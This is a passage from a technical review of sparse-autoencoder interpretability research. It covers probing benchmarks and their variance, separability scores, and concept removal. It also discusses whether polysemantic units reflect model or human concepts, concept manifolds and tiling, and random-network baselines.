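Chanin measured how much one-unit probing scores vary across repeated runs on a single Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 units. He ran two versions of the test five times each, with different random seeds. The newer version uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and fits its classifiers more carefully than the original.

| | Original test, 5 datasets | Newer test, 113 datasets |
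|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with one unit | 0.722 | 0.763 |
| Standard deviation over five runs | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Average accuracy with five units | 0.852 | 0.800 |

A researcher who runs the original test once on each of two SAEs can't trust a difference below 0.035. Scores fall in a narrow range, so many published improvements could be smaller than that. The table also shows that an absolute score means little by itself, since the same SAE's score changes by several points depending on the datasets. Five units scored higher than one in both versions, by 13 points in the original. For many of these concepts, a single unit evidently misses information that other units carry.

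To check whether repeatable probing scores also measure SAE quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic benchmark described earlier, where the true features are known. On tasks that tested for the presence of one particular feature, the probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the units' directions matched the true features, but only 0.31 with the units' F1.

The weak correlation with F1 makes sense because the classifier learns its own cutoff. As Chanin points out, this means the test doesn't penalise units for being active too often. The unit in the invented example above would get a perfect score. One-unit probing can therefore indicate whether an SAE has found roughly the right directions, but it is much weaker evidence of whether any unit isolates a concept.

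When the task combined two or three features with "and" or "or", the one-unit score correlated at 0.48 with the match in direction and at 0.47 with F1. Chanin included these tasks because a human concept may correspond to several features. For example, "the letter L" might combine a feature for the capital with one for the lowercase.

The test is also poor at comparing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and a different variant scored best on the original one-unit test in each of the three rounds. The newer version detected a small but real difference between the variants. He considers the newer version the most reliable measure in the suite, but notes that nobody can fully validate such a measure on a real language model, because the model's true features are unknown.

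### Separating concepts by strength

If a fitted cutoff can turn a broad unit into a good classifier, the strength of an activation must carry information that its presence alone does not. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 and five datasets with labels such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions.

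As a first, cruder measure, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept in a dataset, then counted how many units appeared on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, including nouns and verbs, about 38% of the listed neurons in the model itself appeared on all four lists. An SAE with 16,000 units reduced this overlap to about 18%, and larger SAEs reduced it further.

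A shared unit might nevertheless respond at a different strength to each concept. To capture this, Fereidouni and colleagues compared the distributions of a unit's activations on the different concepts, using a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. For k concepts, it is

separability = √((H(mixture) − average H) / log₂ k).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The mixture combines the k distributions in equal parts, and "average H" is the mean of their separate entropies. The score is 0 if the unit responds identically to every concept, because mixing then adds no spread, and 1 if no two distributions overlap.

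For example, with two concepts and a unit that is either high or low, the score is 0.34 if the unit is high on 70% of one concept's texts and 30% of the other's. The score is 0.53 at 80% and 20%, and 0.71 at 89% and 11%. The table gives the average score over all units for Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Model's own neurons | SAE, 16,000 units | SAE, 65,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
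| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Types of named entity | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The SAEs separated the concepts better than the model's neurons did in every dataset, with the clearest separation for news topics and the weakest for emotions. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring rule, which automatically gave a 1 to any unit that was active on only one concept. A unit that was active on one sports headline and missed all the others would count as perfectly separable. This rule could favour larger SAEs, which tend to have more rarely active units.

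Even a genuine separability score of 1 doesn't mean that a unit isolates a concept. In the restaurant review example, the unit x − 1.5 has activations in separate ranges for bad, mixed and good reviews, so its separability is 1, but its F1 for "mixed review" is only 2/3.

Fereidouni and colleagues then tested whether the differences in strength are useful for removing a concept from the model. The blunt method, full masking, sets every unit that is highly active on the concept to zero. Their own method instead reduces each activation according to how typical it is of the concept:

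new activation = (1 − p) × old activation,

where p is the probability that an activation of that strength came from the target concept, if all the concepts are equally common. It leaves an activation unchanged if it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the unit's average for the concept. To remove "mixed review" from the unit x − 1.5, it would reduce an activation of 1 (a mixed review) to zero and leave an activation of 3 (a good one) alone. Full masking would erase both, and the good reviews would lose their signal as well.

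The researchers scored each method by how much it reduced the model's accuracy or confidence on the target concept, minus the average reduction on the other concepts. Their method did better on SAE units than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and it did the least damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Full masking, which switches off whole units, did better on SAE units in only 19 of the 40, about what chance would give. The comparisons share models and datasets, so they aren't 40 independent tests, but the difference between 38 and 19 is large. Full masking's lack of improvement on SAE units is what one would expect if many of the units that respond to a concept also respond to others.

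## Whether the mismatch lies in the unit or in the human concept

A low F1 means that the inputs that activate a unit differ from those that fit a label, but it doesn't show whether the problem lies in the unit or the label. The best unit for "starts with b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Calling it a bad unit for that reason relies on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the model has the concept "starts with b", that this concept occupies one region of activation space, and that a single unit should represent it.

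### Concepts that people have no word for

Zhang and colleagues treat any set of inputs as a concept, including the set that activates a unit. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic then depends on the observer's vocabulary. An English speaker would say that a unit active on every tiger and every car has two meanings, but someone whose language had a single word for both would say it has one.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such gaps are normal. They hold that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks, and they expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ on close inspection. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in 2017, a single activation that tracked sentiment reasonably well on a standard dataset. They would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript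 M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so we would expect it to have concepts people lack. For ordinary language models, Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ. They also consider the objection that existing words are enough, since a long description can replace a missing word. They reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to combine and reuse. But length doesn't matter for isolation, because a unit isolates a concept if any description of that concept exactly fits the inputs that activate the unit.

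An unfamiliar concept can look like a mixture of several concepts. A commenter on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when the system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

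The first-letter probe showed that Gemma-2-2B's activations contain information about a word's first letter, but not that the model groups words by first letter. When Zhang and colleagues went from a human concept to its chosen unit, and from that unit back to a human concept, they got the original concept in only 0.3% of cases. The units did have some order of their own. For each unit, the researchers found the smallest other unit that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When this larger unit was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs consisted of a general term and a more specific one, such as "news media" and "Reuters". But for 87% of units, the larger unit was much broader.

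Some mismatches clearly come from the SAE. For example, the unit for words that start with s doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can still use that word's first letter. "Words that start with s, except short" is therefore unlikely to be one of the model's concepts, and it isn't a human one either.

### A shape shared by cats and cars

The cat-and-car neuron in Inception v1 was one of the standard examples of polysemanticity. Cammarata, who had helped make it famous, reinterpreted it in his October 2026 essay as a detector of V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car both have a pointed outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Its lack of response to the dobermann rules out "animal faces" as the shared concept.

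According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay made the more modest claim that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. That leaves open whether the neuron responds to V shapes in general or mainly to those on cats and cars.

Cammarata calls the wider pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. One language-model neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". This chain may explain how the neuron acquired its meanings, but it doesn't identify a property that all its inputs share, since "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy". We therefore can't use it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

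thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a harder case from the essay, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses. Decoding the addresses revealed words with "pr". Here the apparent mixture came from the observer's failure to read the input.

Cammarata's estimates suggest that such cases are common. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. These two figures are not directly comparable, because both the tools and the standard changed. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty in the 70% figure comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. In a preliminary audit of the larger model Qwen3-32B, the figure was about 90%, apparently counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.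 Even a neuron with what Cammarata calls "one main job, often with small related offshoots" can be active on many inputs outside that job.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines "single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worried that a partly correct description could miss what a neuron does in combination with other neurons.

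### Testing a new description

The looser the description, the easier it is to claim that a unit represents a coherent concept. "Cats or cars" fits every image it was written to describe, but so would a list of those images. A description is informative only if it predicts how the unit responds to inputs that weren't used to write it, including inputs that should not activate the unit.

| New image | Prediction of "V shape" | Prediction of "cat or car" |
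|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | active | active |
| Corner of a pool table | active | silent |
| Car with no V shape in view | silent | active |
| Snail's shell | silent | silent |

The middle two rows distinguish between the descriptions. The neuron's response to pool tables shows that "cat or car" is incomplete. Cars with no V shape in view would test whether "V shape" is complete. To estimate precision and recall, a researcher would need many images of each kind, chosen before seeing the neuron's response.

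Held-out tests can still mislead if they don't resemble the full range of inputs. Zhang and colleagues tried to describe the unit for b, whose concept is roughly "the letter near the start", with an explicit rule. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. A gap like this can arise when active tokens make up a larger share of the test than of the vocabulary. For example, a rule that correctly classifies 93% of the tokens that activate a unit and 93% of the rest has an F1 of 0.93 on a test with equal numbers of both. If the unit is active on 5% of the vocabulary, the same rule's F1 on the whole vocabulary is only 0.57.

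The researchers also looked for rules that described the overlap of two units, and found one with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of overlaps. For example, one unit responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs for sorting. Their overlap contained words for adding, inserting and deleting, and a rule matched it with an F1 of 0.94. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even when the two units were active together 18 times as often as expected. These failures are reassuring, because they show that the search doesn't find a rule for every overlap.

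Comparing results with chance can also guard against seeing patterns in noise. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) score neurons on whether their top images fall into distinct groups. Their index multiplies three measures, each calibrated against chance: how tightly the images cluster, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how much the clusters differ in meaning. In the image model ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than early ones. However, a high score wouldn't settle the argument about cats and cars, because the top images of a V-shape detector could also form one cluster of cats and another of cars.

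Splitting the neuron in two with an SAE would not settle the argument either. Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on early layers of Inception v1 and split some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler features. But an SAE might also divide a genuine V-shape concept into separate units for pointed animals and pointed vehicles, much as SAEs have separate units for capital L and lowercase l.

### Concepts that form circles and curves

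A model may represent a human concept without forming a compact cluster for it. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* confirms this in Llama-3.1-8B and reports smooth curves or surfaces for years, ages, temperatures and colours. Researchers call such a shape a concept manifold.

Whether a circle prevents isolation depends on the concept. "Day of the week" is harder to isolate than a single day such as "Tuesday". Suppose the days are seven evenly spaced points on a circle and all other text lies at its centre. A ReLU unit that is inactive at the centre can be active on at most four neighbouring days, so at best it has a precision of 1, a recall of 4/7 and an F1 of 0.73. Requiring several units to be active at once doesn't help, because any convex region that contains all seven days also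 contains the centre. Two units can cover all seven days if activity in either one counts as a detection.

Real activations have many more dimensions, and if all the days share another component that other text lacks, a single unit could use it to isolate them. A curved shape therefore doesn't by itself show that a single unit must fail, because that also depends on what else lies inside the curve's hull.

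The model also seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to that of "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Larger jumps can disrupt the output. In a model of "mountain car", a simple driving problem, described in Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, moving the activation in a straight line between two positions of the car garbled the output along the way. The geometry of a circle suggests why the distance matters. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path between neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, close to the curve, but for days three steps apart it is only 0.22 from the centre.

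### Units that tile a curve

SAE training can divide a curve among many units, each active on one stretch, which Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) call tiling in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that in SAEs with more units, each unit was active on a shorter stretch, and so less often.

As an idealised case, suppose the units' directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs each point on the circle exactly from its two nearest units. Points halfway between two adjacent directions then need the largest total activation, so they incur the largest L1 penalty.

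| Units on the circle | Largest total activation | F1 of one unit for the whole circle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.15 |

The penalty falls as units are added, though by less each time. The last column assumes that each unit does not activate on any other data, so its precision is 1 and only its recall falls. A researcher looking for "day of the week" would give these units lower and lower scores as the SAE grew, although each might detect a particular day very well.

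Tiling could also take units away from other concepts. Michaud and colleagues model SAE training as a choice of how many units to assign to each feature. For example, a simple feature might be present on 1 in 10,000 inputs and add 1 to the loss each time if it has no unit, but only a sparsity penalty of 0.1 if it has one. Giving it a unit then lowers the average loss by 0.00009. If a circle is present on 10% of inputs, an extra tile that lowers the loss on those inputs by 0.001 lowers the average loss by 0.0001. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by adding the tile and leaving the rare feature without a unit.

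Whether this happens on a large scale depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall as i^−(1+α), and let the loss on each curve fall as n^−β when it has n units. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N units finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many units finds only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features, because most of its units went to the manifold.

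Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this position, since both rates are unknown for language models. But Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra units early on and didn't tile. If features in real models vary in strength in this way, tiling may be a minor problem.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tests five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and distinguishes three outcomes. If a small, fixed group of units is active along the whole curve, each unit detects the general concept, and their strengths together give the position. If the units divide the curve cleanly, each can isolate a particular value. The third outcome, dilution, is a mixture in which many overlapping units cover the curve redundantly. The SAEs mostly showed dilution, and reconstructing a curve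 took many more units than the number of dimensions it occupied.

Units that respond to years can differ from human categories and still be easy to describe. Most of the SAEs had some units that were active on years with the same final digit and others that carried information about the decade. A unit for "years ending in 4" would detect 1994 with a precision of only 1/10 over a century, but combined with a unit for the 1990s, it would isolate 1994 exactly. Ten clean digit units and ten clean decade units could identify each of the 100 years in a century, whereas using one unit per year would take 100 units.

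### Whether one unit should carry the concept

The example of the years suggests that giving each concept its own unit is sometimes wasteful. It is also unclear which set of units should be the standard. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and found no canonical set, meaning one that every large enough SAE learns. For example, the unit for female words no longer covered "Lily" in a larger SAE, so a label can match a unit at one size and not at another even though the language model is the same.

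Differences between training runs can have a similar cause. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* points out that several tilings of a curve may be equally valid. If eight units tile a circle evenly, rotating them all by half a tile gives the same average loss. But a unit that was centred on Tuesday may now be centred between Tuesday and Wednesday, and its F1 for "Tuesday" will fall. This doesn't explain every unstable unit. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the true features were single directions, and most SAEs still missed nearly all of them.

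SAE units may not be the best place to look for a complex concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a set of features as SAE units. They use these neurons to trace which parts of the model contribute to an output. This weakens one reason for preferring SAE units, but a description can be sparse without its parts matching human concepts.

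Shafran and colleagues (2026) used regions of activation space instead of single directions, an idea related to the prototypes in SpaDE. A region can have a location and a limited extent, so it can describe just one patch of a curve. A concept such as "day of the week" could still need several regions.

Researchers can also keep the SAE and look for groups of units. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* does this with an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly each pair of units is linked after accounting for how often each is active and for its links to other units. Units that tend to be active together get positive links, while units that cover different parts of a curve get negative ones. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. Similarity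 between the units' directions was a poor guide to these groups, because units that cover distant parts of a curve may point in different directions.

The researchers describe this grouping as a workaround, because units that respond to several things make the links less clear. There are also more ways to choose a group than a single unit, which raises the risk of fitting a description after the fact. A group proposed for "temperature" should activate on new text about temperature and stay distinct from groups for other quantities.

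### Isolation without use

Even if a unit matches a human concept perfectly, the model may not use that concept. Suppose an activation vector has two entries and the later layers use only the first. If the second entry is positive exactly when the text is in French, a unit with weights (0, 1) isolates French, but setting that unit to zero would not change the model's output.

SAEs trained on transformers with random weights show that this is a practical concern. These transformers have learned nothing, yet their SAEs can contain units that people find interpretable, and the usual summary scores are often similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. One possible reason is that the structure is already in the text and random layers largely preserve it. For example, a random network's input layer assigns each token a fixed random vector. If these vectors have length 1 and 4,096 entries,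 the dot product of any two is typically only about 1/64 in size. A unit aligned with the vector for "Tuesday", with a cutoff of 0.5, would therefore isolate that word almost perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about weeks.

Some units from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and a random network is a useful baseline for identifying them. A unit for a single word is weak evidence of learning, because a random network can produce one too. The evidence is stronger when a unit responds to the same idea in several languages, because nothing in random vectors would link "home" to the Spanish "hogar".

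Researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses a concept. Chanin and colleagues did so by setting the "short" unit to zero. Moving the Wednesday activation towards Thursday similarly tests whether the model uses a position on a curve. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. When many overlapping units cover a curve, setting one to zero may barely change the output even if the model relies on the concept, because the remaining units still carry most of the information.
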